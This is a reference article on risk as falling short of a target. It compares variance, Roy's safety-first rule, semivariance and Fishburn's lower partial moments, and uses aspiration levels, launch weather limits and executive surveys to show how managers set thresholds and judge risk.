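# Risk as falling short of a target: how organisations judge risk and set thresholds

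## Risk, targets and thresholds: the basic ideas

Risk has two common meanings in the study of organisations. In decision theory and finance it usually means variance, a measure of how widely the possible results of a choice spread above and below their average. Managers mostly use the word to mean the chance of falling short of a level they need to reach, or the size of the shortfall. The two meanings often lead to the same verdict on a choice, but sometimes to opposite ones.

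Suppose a manager has to choose between two projects. The first will return either $9 million or $11 million, and the second either $4 million or $16 million, with even odds in both cases. Each returns $10 million on average. If risk means spread, the second project is much riskier. If risk means the chance of missing a target, the answer depends on the target. When head office expects $12 million, the first project is certain to fall short and the second succeeds half the time, so the second is less risky. When head office expects $8 million, the first project always succeeds and the second falls short half the time, so the first is less risky by both definitions.

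### Distribution, mean and variance

A probability distribution lists the possible results and the probability of each. For the second project, the possible results are $4 million and $16 million, each with probability one half. Most real projects have a continuous range of possible results, but the idea is the same.

The mean, or expected value, is the probability-weighted average of the results. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from the mean, weighted by the same probabilities. In symbols, if result *y*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ, the mean is *E* = Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ and the variance is *V* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *E*)². Both results of the first project lie $1 million from the mean, so its variance is 1, in squared millions of dollars. Both results of the second lie $6 million from the mean, so its variance is 36. Because squared dollars are hard to picture, people often quote the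 square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, which is $1 million for the first project and $6 million for the second.

Squaring gives a great deal of weight to results far from the mean. It also removes the sign, so a result far above the mean adds as much variance as one equally far below. For example, one project might return $9 million with 90% probability and $19 million with 10%, while another returns $11 million with 90% probability and $1 million with 10%. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 9. The first offers a modest return with a small chance of a windfall, and the second a slightly better return with a small chance of near-total loss. They are equally risky when measured by variance, but a manager who fears the loss would be unlikely to consider them so.

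### Why finance measures risk by variance

The economist Harry Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that an investor should simply maximise expected return. Diversification is common and sensible, but an investor who followed the rule would never have a reason to diversify and would put everything into the one security with the highest expected return. Markowitz proposed that investors should want expected return and dislike variance, and should choose among "efficient" portfolios, which have the least variance for a given expected return or more, and the highest expected return for a given variance or less. Variance is convenient here because a portfolio's variance can be calculated from the variances of its parts and their covariances, which measure how far each pair moves together. Someone who takes a half share in each of two independent projects like the wide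 one above still expects $10 million, but the variance falls from 36 to 18. If the two projects always succeed or fail together, the variance stays at 36. For the same reason, in Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of sixty securities spread over railways, mining, utilities and manufacturing.

He had forerunners. In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that investors might summarise their prospects by a mean and some measure of dispersion, though Sullivan (2011) points out in *A.D. Roy* that Hicks did not say which measure. Bruno de Finetti applied mean and variance to reinsurance in 1940, according to the encyclopedia article *Modern portfolio theory*.

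Markowitz made a fairly modest claim for variance. He remarked that in most financial writing one could replace the word "risk" with "variance of return" and hardly change the apparent meaning. This remark describes how people wrote about securities and is no evidence of how managers think. He also thought the rule suited investment better than speculation. He suggested that a person's taste for gambling may have to do with the third moment of the distribution, the average *cubed* distance from the mean. Cubing keeps the sign, so the third moment does separate the windfall project above (+72) from the near-total-loss project (−72). Markowitz recommended the rule as a working maxim for institutions that want yield, dislike risk and avoid gambling. The manager who must find $12 million is in a different position, because only a wide spread offers any chance of success.

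### Aspiration levels and survival points

A target is a level of result that separates success from failure for the person deciding. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the classic explanation of why people judge results this way, even though more is generally better than less. The standard theory of rational choice requires a person to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently and, in most versions, know their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that they simplify, for example by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones.

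Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers any price of at least $15,000 satisfactory. That threshold is the seller's aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology, and the seller accepts the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough instead of comparing all the options to find the best.

Simon gave two reasons for classing both $16,000 and $25,000 simply as satisfactory, even though a seller would prefer the second. First, offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the choice between the two never arises. Second, where each extra dollar matters less than the one before, dividing offers into good enough and not good enough may approximate the seller's real preferences quite well. The method can also save a great deal of effort. Simon tried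 it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow something like 10²⁴ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100, by a rough estimate from his own experiments.

The aspiration level need not be arbitrary. In an appendix, Simon showed that a fully informed seller would set each day's acceptance price equal to the price the seller could expect on average by waiting. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be $12,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by Friday. On Friday the seller has to take the best offer, which is $15,000 on average, so Thursday's acceptance price should be $15,000. A seller who waits on Wednesday therefore has an even chance of getting $18,000 on Thursday or falling back on Friday's average of $15,000, so Wednesday's acceptance price should be $16,500. This calculation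 requires the whole distribution of future offers, which real sellers seldom know. Simon thought they start with a high price and adjust it as they see what offers come in. More generally, he expected the aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). According to *Performance Feedback Theory*, their premise is that a firm strives for satisfactory rather than maximum performance. An organisation's aspiration level is the target it derives from its own past results and those of comparable organisations. Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe Cyert and March's account as also including the organisation's previous aspiration level, with each reference point weighted by the attention it gets. A company that earned $10 million last year while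 its competitors earned $14 million might therefore arrive at the $12 million target in the opening example.

Simon's fully informed seller bases the acceptance price on the offers still to come, so it is always within reach. The company's figure, however, comes from the past and from other companies, and there may be no project now available with a mean that high. In that case, a manager who keeps to the figure can reach it only through a project with enough spread. Simon's principle that aspirations fall after disappointment would ease this problem, but how fast they fall in real organisations is an empirical question.

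An organisation also has a survival point, which is below the aspiration level and marks the level of results or resources under which the organisation fails. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, contrasts the older theory, in which the aspiration level is the only reference point, with a later one in which attention shifts between the aspiration level and the survival point. Suppose the company goes bankrupt if the project returns less than $5 million. The wide project then has an even chance of reaching the $12 million target and an even chance of bankrupting the company, while the narrow one is sure to miss the target but keeps the company alive. A manager thinking about the target has a reason to take the wide project, but the same manager thinking about bankruptcy has a stronger reason to refuse it. Asking only whether managers "like risk" will therefore get different answers from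 the same person on different days, depending on which reference point they have in mind.

### Targets, thresholds and constraints

Organisations set targets, thresholds and constraints, which people mix up in everyday language. A target is a level someone wants to reach. A threshold is a level set in advance that, when crossed, changes what the organisation may or must do. A constraint is a requirement that nobody may relax, however much that would help other goals.

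A rocket launch has all of these. The launch date is a target, because an earlier date is better than a later one and a slip of two days is less serious than a slip of two months. The temperature limit is a threshold. For Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon, NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* (2026) forbade crews to begin loading propellant if the 24-hour average temperature at two heights was below 41.4°F. The criteria also forbade a launch if the temperature at both heights stayed below a set limit for 30 minutes. That limit was between 38°F and 49°F, depending on wind and humidity. The temperature limit is also a constraint if the people in charge may not set it aside to meet the launch date.

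In this case NASA kept to its limit and moved the date. When forecasters predicted severe cold in Florida for the end of January 2026, NASA (2026) postponed a fuelling rehearsal because the expected weather would violate launch conditions. This ruled out launching on 6 or 7 February and made 8 February the earliest date. The rehearsal then exposed problems with the rocket and the capsule, and Scientific American's *NASA delays Artemis II moon mission after critical test raises issues* (2026) reported that these pushed the mission to March at the earliest. It finally lifted off on 1 April. Keeping to the weather limit had moved the earliest launch date by only two days, so the decision shows little about what managers would do if a limit meant a delay of two months.

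Forty years earlier, on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch with the boosters' rubber seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that there was no launch criterion for the temperature of the booster joints. He thought the engineers were proposing a new one on the eve of launch, and that it might prevent NASA from flying until April. He also disputed their reading of the data. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, the launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. Because nobody had set the limit beforehand, the engineers had to argue for it when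 accepting it would disrupt the schedule most.

A written limit would not have been enough, however. The Presidential Commission also found that after seal damage on an earlier flight NASA had placed a formal "launch constraint" on later ones, and that Mulloy had waived it six times in a row before Challenger. It was a threshold in the sense used here, because somebody had to sign a waiver, but it was not a constraint. The same is true of the rule on weather in the area where ships recovered the spent boosters. Conditions that night were outside the limits, but the rule was advisory and required only that managers discuss the matter, which they did before going ahead with the launch.

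In a mathematical model, the distinction between a target and a constraint can disappear. Simon noted that a planner who requires profit to exceed some amount, instead of maximising it, adds one more inequality to those the plan must already satisfy, such as the limit set by the available work force. The difference matters when no plan satisfies every inequality, because the planner can lower the profit target but cannot produce more workers by wanting them. A limit on seal temperature reflects a physical fact, the way rubber behaves in the cold, but people chose the number and can move or waive it. So an organisation that wants such a limit to hold has to decide beforehand which other requirement it will relax if it cannot meet them all.

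How often managers relax a safety threshold to meet a performance target depends partly on how they think about risk. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) concluded that critical performance targets strongly affect managers' decisions, and that the classical conception of risk explains risk taking in organisations only imperfectly. These conclusions don't establish how widely managers think of risk as falling short of a target, or whether thinking this way changes the risks they take or only how they talk about them. If it does change the risks they take, a manager who is behind on a target has a motive to treat a safety threshold as negotiable, and the people who set thresholds, including AI developers, have to allow for that.

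## Measuring risk by variance and by shortfall

A manager worried about missing a target may care how likely a miss is, how large it would be on average, or how bad the worst misses could get. Each concern needs a different measure, and these measures can rank the same options differently from one another and from variance. The oldest of them dates from the same year as Markowitz's article on portfolios.

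### Roy's safety-first rule

In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the economist A. D. Roy considered an investor whose main concern is to avoid disaster, meaning any return below some level *t*. Such an investor should choose the portfolio that minimises P(*x* < *t*), the probability that the return *x* falls short of the target *t*.

Applying the rule exactly requires the whole distribution of returns, but investors often have little more than estimates of the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*. Chebyshev's inequality made the rule usable, as Jansen and colleagues (2000) explain in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*. When the mean is above *t*, the probability of a return at or below *t* cannot exceed *σ*²/(*μ* − *t*)², whatever the shape of the distribution. An investor who cannot calculate the probability can instead minimise this upper limit by choosing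 the portfolio with the highest value of (*μ* − *t*)/*σ*, which is the number of standard deviations between the mean and *t*.

The ceiling is often much too high. For a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, the ceiling on the probability of falling below 5 is 64%, but the true probability is about 11%. If all the returns are normal, the ratio still ranks the portfolios correctly, because the probability of shortfall is Φ((*t* − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below *z*. Pav (2015) notes in *Safety Third* that Roy's criterion is then equivalent to the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance that divides the mean return above a benchmark by the standard deviation. For the two to be equivalent, the benchmark has to be the investor's disaster level.

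The choice of disaster level *t* can decide which portfolio is safer. Suppose one portfolio has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and another has mean 14 and standard deviation 10. If *t* is 5, the ratios of (mean − *t*) to standard deviation are 1.25 and 0.9, so the first portfolio is safer. If *t* is 8, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second is safer.

### Semivariance

Markowitz came to prefer semivariance, which counts only bad results, to variance as a measure of risk. Estrada (2007), in *Mean-Semivariance Optimization*, points out that Markowitz devoted a chapter of his 1959 book to semivariance and argued that it tends to produce better portfolios than variance. In the book's 1991 edition, Markowitz called it "the more plausible measure of risk".

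Target semivariance is the average of (*t* − *x*)² over all results, where *t* is the target and *x* is the result, counting zero for any result that meets the target. Markowitz also considered a version that uses the mean in place of a fixed target. For symmetric distributions, this version is half the variance, so it ranks options in the same order as variance does.

Semivariance has the advantage that a windfall cannot count against an option. Suppose one project returns $10 million for certain, and another returns $10 million with 90% probability and $20 million with 10%. The second never returns less than the first, but it has a mean of 11 and a variance of 9. An investor who subtracts half the variance from the mean would score it at 6.5 and choose the first project, which scores 10. With a target of $10 million, both projects have a semivariance of zero, so an investor who used semivariance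 instead would choose the second for its higher mean.

According to Estrada, Markowitz cited cost, convenience and familiarity as his reasons for building his method on variance rather than semivariance. On the computers of the 1950s, finding the best portfolios took two to four times as long with semivariance as with variance. It also required the whole joint distribution of returns, while the variance method needed only means, variances and covariances.

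Semivariance is less convenient than variance because an investor cannot know which years count towards it before choosing the portfolio's weights. In 1997 the American S&P 500 index rose by 31.0% and the Japanese Nikkei 225 fell by 21.2%, both in dollars. In Estrada's data, a portfolio with 80% in the S&P and 20% in the Nikkei gained 20.6% that year, while one with 10% in the S&P and 90% in the Nikkei lost 16.0%. If the target is zero, 1997 adds nothing to the first portfolio's semivariance but a good deal to the second's. The covariances used to calculate variance stay the same whatever the weights.

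Estrada proposed an approximation that avoids the difficulty. The chapter *Avoiding the Downside* goes further and states that Markowitz had already solved the problem in 1959, with a fast method that works directly from past returns. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor reason to prefer variance today, although measuring shortfall still requires data on the whole distribution.

### Fishburn's model

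The decision theorist Peter Fishburn brought these measures into one formula in 1977. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, set it out as

*R* = ∫ (*t* − *x*)^α d*F*(*x*), taken over all results *x* below the target *t*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability of a result no higher than *x*, and α, which is zero or more, sets how much the size of a miss matters. For a project with a few possible results, the integral is a sum over the results below the target. Each term is the size of the miss, raised to the power α, multiplied by the probability of that result. Finance texts such as *Alternative risk measures* call this quantity a lower partial moment.

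Three values of α give familiar measures:

- With α = 0, every miss counts as 1, because any positive number to the power zero is 1. The sum is then the probability of shortfall, which Roy's rule minimises.
- With α = 1, every miss counts at its actual size, so the sum is the mean shortfall.
- With α = 2, the formula squares each miss and gives the target semivariance.

α can also take values in between. A miss of 9 counts three times as much as a miss of 1 when α = ½, nine times as much when α = 1, and 81 times as much when α = 2.

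Fishburn compared options by mean and risk. One option beats another if its mean is at least as high, its risk is no higher, and at least one of the two is strictly better. If one option has both a higher mean and a higher risk than the other, the rule does not rank them. In the two worked examples below, the means are equal, so the ranking depends only on risk.

The value of α also determines whether a person gambles when below the target. Suppose the target is zero and the choice is between losing 10 for certain and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. Both options have a mean of −10. The risk of the certain loss is 10^α, and the risk of the gamble is half of 20^α, or 10^α × 2^(α−1). The gamble therefore has the lower risk when α is below 1, and the certain loss has the lower risk when α is above 1. With α = ½, the risk is about 3.2 for the certain loss and 2.2 for the gamble. With α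 = 2, it is 100 for the certain loss and 200 for the gamble. Laughhunn and colleagues used choices like this one to measure α in managers.

The result follows from how the penalty grows with the shortfall. When α is below 1, each further dollar of shortfall hurts less than the one before, so doubling a miss less than doubles the harm. A person would therefore rather take an even chance of a double miss or no miss than accept a single miss for certain. When α is above 1, each further dollar hurts more, and the person prefers the certain miss. In utility theory, the value a person puts on results below the target, −(*t* − *x*)^α, is convex when α is below 1 (risk seeking) and concave when α is above 1 (risk aversion). When α = 1, it is a straight line, and the person is indifferent between the gamble and the certain miss.

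### Example one: equal means and variances

Gamble X pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Gamble Y pays −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. X and Y are the near-total-loss and windfall projects from the previous section with their common mean of 10 subtracted. Both have mean 0 and variance 9.

If the target is 0, X falls short of it one time in ten, by 9, so its risk is 0.1 × 9^α. Y falls short nine times in ten, by 1, so its risk is 0.9 for any α.

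| | Risk of X | Risk of Y | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, probability of shortfall | 0.1 | 0.9 | Y |
| α = 1, mean shortfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | neither |
| α = 2, target semivariance | 8.1 | 0.9 | X |

Two managers with the same target and the same forecasts could therefore disagree about which gamble is riskier, and both would be right by their own measure. A sales manager who loses a bonus for any miss has reason to consider Y riskier, while a treasurer who can cover a loss of 1 but not 9 has reason to consider X riskier.

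The tie at α = 1 arises because the target equals the mean. Shortfalls below the mean always balance gains above it, once weighted by probability, so reflecting a gamble about its mean leaves its mean shortfall unchanged. If the target is 0.5 instead, the mean shortfalls are 0.95 for X and 1.35 for Y.

The same pair also shows how far Roy's ratio can mislead when returns are not normal. With a disaster level of −2, the ratio is 0.67 for both gambles. The normal formula therefore gives each a 25% probability of disaster, but the true probabilities are 10% for X and zero for Y. Pav extends Roy's criterion to non-normal returns with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a formula that adjusts the normal curve for features such as lopsidedness.

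### Example two: normal returns with different spreads

Two projects can have normally distributed returns with the same mean of 10 but standard deviations of 4 and 10. Their variances are then 16 and 100, so the second is always riskier by that measure.

The formula for Φ above gives the probability of shortfall. In *Risk, Reward, and Beyond*, Vandenbroucke and Das (2018) derive a formula for the mean shortfall that amounts to (*t* − *μ*)Φ(*z*) + *σ*φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ* and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. With a target of 15, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, *z* is 1.25 and the mean shortfall is 5 × 0.894 + 4 × 0.183, or about 5.2.

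| | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target 5: probability of shortfall | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Target 5: mean shortfall | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Target 15: probability of shortfall | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Target 15: mean shortfall | 5.2 | 7.0 |

With the low target, the wide project has both the higher probability of shortfall and the larger mean shortfall. With the high target, it is safer by probability of shortfall, since it has a 31% chance of success against 11% for the narrow project. Its mean shortfall is still larger, because it misses by about 10 on average when it falls short, against about 6 for the narrow project.

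When two projects have normally distributed returns with the same mean, the one with the wider spread is more likely to miss a target below that mean and less likely to miss a target above it. If the target equals the mean, each project has a 50% chance of falling short.

A manager who chooses the wide project to reach 15 is therefore choosing the one less likely to miss that target. But someone else in the company who has to pay for the shortfall could rightly object that this choice raises the expected cost from 5.2 to 7.0.

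### Spreading results around an unchanged mean

As the second example illustrates, spreading results around an unchanged mean never lowers the mean shortfall, but it can lower the probability of shortfall.

To see why, start with a project that pays *x* and add a fair side bet *e*, whose average is zero whatever *x* turns out to be. The total, *x* + *e*, has the same mean as *x* but a wider spread, a change economists call a mean-preserving spread. For any given value of *x*, the result after the bet is *t* − *x* − *e* below the target, and the shortfall is this amount or, if the amount is negative, zero. The average shortfall is therefore at least the average of *t* − *x* − *e*, which is *t* − *x*, and it cannot be negative. So it is at least as large as the shortfall before the bet, which was the greater of *t* − *x* and zero. Since this is true for each value of *x*, it is true of the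 project as a whole.

The same holds for every α above 1, including α = 2, which gives target semivariance. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and this is true of any power above 1. So if the bet cannot lower the average shortfall, it cannot lower the average squared shortfall.

The argument fails when α = 0, because the measure is then the probability of missing the target, regardless of the size of the miss. A bet can therefore reduce measured risk by lifting some results over the target, even if it pushes others further below. In the opening example of this reference, the wide project ($4 million or $16 million) is a mean-preserving spread of the narrow one ($9 million or $11 million). With a target of $12 million, moving from the narrow project to the wide one lowers the probability of shortfall from 1 to ½ but raises the mean shortfall from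 $2 million to $4 million.

When α is between 0 and 1, either project can be the riskier one. At α = ½, the wide project is still slightly riskier, at 1.41 against 1.37. The order changes only when α falls a little below ½, so the wide project looks safer at this target only to someone who cares quite little about the size of a miss.

### Objections to counting only the probability

Judging risk only by the probability of missing a target is simple, but it leaves out the size of the miss. Suppose the target is $12 million, and a manager can either take $11.9 million for certain or accept a gamble with a 1% chance of $12 million and a 99% chance of nothing. The certain result has a 100% probability of shortfall and the gamble 99%, so the gamble is safer by this criterion, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

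The criterion also depends only on whether a result reaches the target, not on how far above or below it the result falls. Missing the target by one dollar counts as a failure, and missing it by another million makes no difference. A small change in the target can reverse the ranking of two projects, even when the target is only a round number or a guess.

But the criterion is at least consistent. It assigns each option one number, so if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that this is not true of a similar-sounding rule, which is to choose whichever of two options is more likely to leave one better off. For example, suppose three gambles each have three equally likely results: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first beats the second, the second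 beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This cycle arises from judging each gamble against whichever other one is on offer, and a fixed target avoids it.

There are also situations where the size of a miss doesn't matter. Jansen and colleagues suggest it may be better to treat all returns below a survival threshold as equally risky. This seems reasonable for the owners of a company with limited liability, who can lose only what they put in. Once the company is bankrupt, further losses fall on its creditors, so the size of the miss still matters to them.

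Another defence treats the probability of shortfall as the first consideration but not the only one. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, recommends a rule called lexicographic safety first, under which a farmer first looks for crops and methods with an acceptably low chance of disaster and then chooses among them by expected income. Roumasset argues that this is closer to how people can reason than the standard theory, which applies to poor farmers only under restrictive assumptions. A farmer following the rule would reject the absurd gamble above if they treated a return of nothing as the disaster. Someone must still decide what counts as disaster and how much chance of it is acceptable, as with risk thresholds for AI models.

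### Adding a penalty for failure to expected utility

A third defence treats the probability of success as one of several things a person values. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, each result has a numerical utility, and a person chooses the option with the highest average utility. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, add the overall probabilities of success and failure to this average. They show that the resulting model is still an expected utility model, but with a utility function that jumps at the aspiration level.

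The probability of failure is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the result falls short and 0 when it doesn't. Subtracting a penalty λ times this probability from average utility is therefore the same as subtracting λ from the utility of every failing result and then taking the average. Bakó and Neszveda (2024) use this simple version in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*.

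Suppose a manager values each project at its mean return minus $5 million times the probability of shortfall. With a target of $12 million, the narrow project in the opening example is worth $5 million (10 − 5) and the wide one $7.5 million (10 − 2.5), so the manager chooses the wide one. With a target of $8 million, they are worth $10 million and $7.5 million, so the manager chooses the narrow one, even though the manager's preferences haven't changed. The absurd gamble is also no longer attractive, because the certain $11.9 million is worth $6.9 million and the 1% chance of $12 million is worth about −$4.8 million.

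In Fishburn's model with α below 1, a person below the target seeks risk even when no option can reach it. With a fixed penalty, a person whose possible results all fall short incurs the penalty whatever they choose, so the choice depends on ordinary utility, which may well be risk averse. The penalty makes a gamble more attractive to them only if it might reach the target.

The jump remains, and it has odd consequences close to the target. The manager above would give up a certain $11.9 million for a 90% chance of $12 million and a 10% chance of nothing, because the gamble is valued at 10.3 and the certain amount at 6.9. The manager would thus sacrifice $1.1 million in expected return to avoid a certain shortfall of $0.1 million, and would still take the gamble if the certain amount were only $1 below the target.

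Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, distinguish a desire to succeed by however small a margin from a desire to avoid even the slightest failure. Each desire makes a person willing to gamble when failure is likely enough and cautious when success is likely enough. Alaoui and Penta prove that a person can have both desires at the same threshold only if utility jumps there. If utility only becomes steeper or flatter at the threshold, the reward for crossing it shrinks to nothing as the shortfall shrinks.

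The evidence for such a jump is mixed. Bakó and Neszveda cite research on marathon runners, who tend to set themselves a target and care little how far they miss it by, and on companies, whose reported earnings show a break at the level they aim for. But in *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven ran two experiments to test for a jump at zero, where researchers often assume that people place their aspiration level. They found no support for one, with either simple or complex lotteries. This counts against zero as a universal target, but it is much weaker evidence against a jump for a manager whose target comes from head office, because nobody had given zero that kind of importance for the participants.

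### Expected utility as the chance of meeting an uncertain target

The jump disappears if the target is uncertain. Suppose head office has not yet decided whether the target will be $8 million or $12 million. A return of $11 million then has some chance of meeting the target. If the lower target has probability *q*, the narrow project succeeds with probability *q*, because both its results fall between the two figures. The wide project succeeds half the time with either target. A manager who wants the best chance of success should choose the narrow project if *q* is above ½ and the wide one if it is below.

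With more possible targets, the chance of success rises in smaller steps, and in the limit it becomes a smooth curve. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that this curve can be any utility function whatever, provided that utility never falls as results improve and has a lowest and a highest value. Rescale the utility function *U* so that it runs from 0 to 1. It then has all the properties of a cumulative probability distribution, so there is some random target *T* for which *U*(*x*) is the probability that *x* meets *T*. If *T* is independent of the project's result *X*, then

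P(*X* meets *T*) = Σ *p*ᵢ P(*x*ᵢ meets *T*) = Σ *p*ᵢ *U*(*x*ᵢ),

which is the expected utility of *X*. Maximising expected utility and maximising the chance of meeting an uncertain target are the same thing mathematically.

Under this reading, a person's attitude to risk reflects their beliefs about the target. If every target between $0 and $20 million is equally likely, *U* is a straight line and only the mean matters. If low targets are the most likely, *U* is concave and the person is risk averse. If the target is probably close to the present position, *U* is convex below that position and concave above it, which is the S shape that prospect theory describes for losses and gains.

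Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, offer an interpretation that returns to Roy's idea. The person wants to minimise the probability of ruin but doesn't know exactly where ruin begins. This answers both objections to the probability criterion, because a slightly lower result only slightly lowers the chance of being safe, and a much lower result can lower it a great deal. However, they write that none of their interpretations seemed completely convincing to them.

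The equivalence does not show that people think in targets. Bordley and LiCalzi stress that someone who obeys the usual axioms of rational choice might be doing either calculation, and nobody could tell which from the choices alone. The equivalence also does not justify treating an uncertain target as known, because a single fixed target corresponds to a utility function with one step, which is a very unusual set of preferences about money.

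The equivalence also requires the target to be independent of the result. Suppose two funds have the same distribution of returns as a share index, but one copies the index exactly and the other moves independently of it. If the target is to do at least as well as the index, the first fund always succeeds and the second succeeds about half the time. Expected utility based on each fund's own return rates them equally. For this reason Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as a special case of a more general method in which target and result may be related. When several things matter at once, such as profit and safety, the equivalence holds for some well-known types of utility function but not for all, according to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*.

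### When variance and shortfall agree

Variance and shortfall measures agree most closely when returns are normal and the target is below the mean. Of two projects with equal means, the one with the larger variance then has the larger probability of shortfall, mean shortfall and target semivariance. If the target is above the mean, the project with the larger variance has the smaller probability of shortfall, but its mean shortfall and target semivariance are still larger.

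The agreement extends to whole portfolios whose means differ. Vandenbroucke and Das describe earlier work by Das and others on investors who want the highest expected return, subject to a limit on the probability of falling below a target. If returns are normal, such an investor's portfolio is also efficient in Markowitz's sense. One example has three assets, with expected returns of 5%, 10% and 25% and standard deviations of 5%, 20% and 50%. An investor who accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than 10% should put about 54% of the money in the first asset, 27% in the second and 19% in the third. An investor with no target but a particular degree of aversion to variance would choose the same portfolio.

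This helps to explain why finance could keep using variance for so long even though Markowitz thought semivariance more plausible. The choice of measure may make little practical difference when a portfolio holds many ordinary shares and its returns are not too far from normal. *Downside Loss Aversion and Portfolio Management* compares portfolios chosen by variance with those chosen by lower partial moments. It finds them almost the same when returns are nearly normal, but significantly different when returns have large left tails, meaning a substantial chance of very bad results.

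A manager's projects are often of the second kind, with a small chance of disaster or of a breakthrough. Variance and target semivariance can rank two such projects in opposite order, even when the target equals the mean. A long shot that pays −1 with probability 0.95 and +19 with probability 0.05 has a mean of 0, as does gamble X from the first example. The long shot's variance is 19, more than twice that of X, but with a target of 0 its semivariance is 0.95, less than an eighth of X's 8.1.

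## What managers mean by risk

Researchers have asked managers what risk means and offered them gambles to find out whether they think of it as variance or as shortfall. Both methods show that managers care mostly about bad results. The findings conflict on how much the size of a bad result matters, and on whether a target is part of what managers mean by risk or only changes how much risk they accept.

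### Interviews and surveys

In 1969 James Mao held day-long interviews with top managers at eight companies, according to a summary in *Author Index of Reviewed Capital Budgeting Articles*. He wanted to compare how companies chose investments with the methods finance theory recommends, and he asked executives what they understood by investment risk. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, quote one who answered, "Risk is the prospect of not meeting the target rate of return." The executive added that a project certain to meet the target carried no risk.

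Mao, who published the interviews in 1970, judged the executives' answers to be consistent with semivariance. But this answer fits semivariance no better than the other shortfall measures, since all of them are zero when a project is certain to meet the target. If anything, "the prospect of not meeting" a target sounds more like the probability of shortfall. The executives could rarely have calculated a semivariance, because Mao found that they struggled most to get a reliable probability distribution for future cash flows. His interviews are reasonable evidence that these managers looked at results below a target, but weak evidence of how they weighed a large miss against a small one.

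Petty and Scott later surveyed many more companies, sending a questionnaire to the chief financial officer of every firm in the Fortune 500 directory of May 1977. 35% replied. According to Payne and colleagues, they most often defined a risky investment in terms of the probability of not achieving a target rate of return. A finance officer whose company approves projects by comparing them with a required rate might define risk this way out of habit, and might judge risks outside the capital budget differently.

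March and Shapira drew on Shapira's interviews with executives and a survey of executives by MacCrimmon and Wehrung. MacCrimmon and Wehrung found that executives knew the rule of maximising expected utility but did not use it. Shapira found that managers considered only the possible bad results when they judged risk, and that very large losses worried them most. He later reported a survey of seven hundred managers in *Risk Taking* (1995).

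### Probabilities, targets and gambling

March and Shapira concluded that, unlike the decision makers of classical theory, these managers were quite insensitive to probability estimates, focused on critical performance targets, and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling.

Shapira found that managers dealt with uncertainty by building scenarios of what might happen instead of estimating probabilities. If a manager who thinks this way learns that a project could lose $50 million, they will ask how the loss could happen and whether the company could survive it. But they may react in much the same way whether the probability of the loss is 2% or 4%.

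*Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Riabacke, 2006) found a similar pattern in interviews with twelve managers at two Swedish forest companies. Only one said he tried to calculate risk. The others relied mostly on experience and intuition, and several said they sometimes ignored the figures they had when buying another company. Riabacke acknowledged that twelve managers in one industry cannot represent managers in general, but their answers suggest that the pattern persisted after computing became cheap.

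Shortfall measures and variance both fit this finding poorly, because they weight results by probability. A manager who responds to the size of a possible loss but barely to its probability is closer to judging projects by their worst case. The finance officers who defined risk as the "probability" of missing a target may have meant only that a miss was a real possibility.

The influence of targets is easier to reconcile with shortfall measures. In March and Shapira's study, managers who were meeting a target, such as a budget, tried to avoid anything that might produce a bad result, while those whose plans were in danger were ready to take risks.

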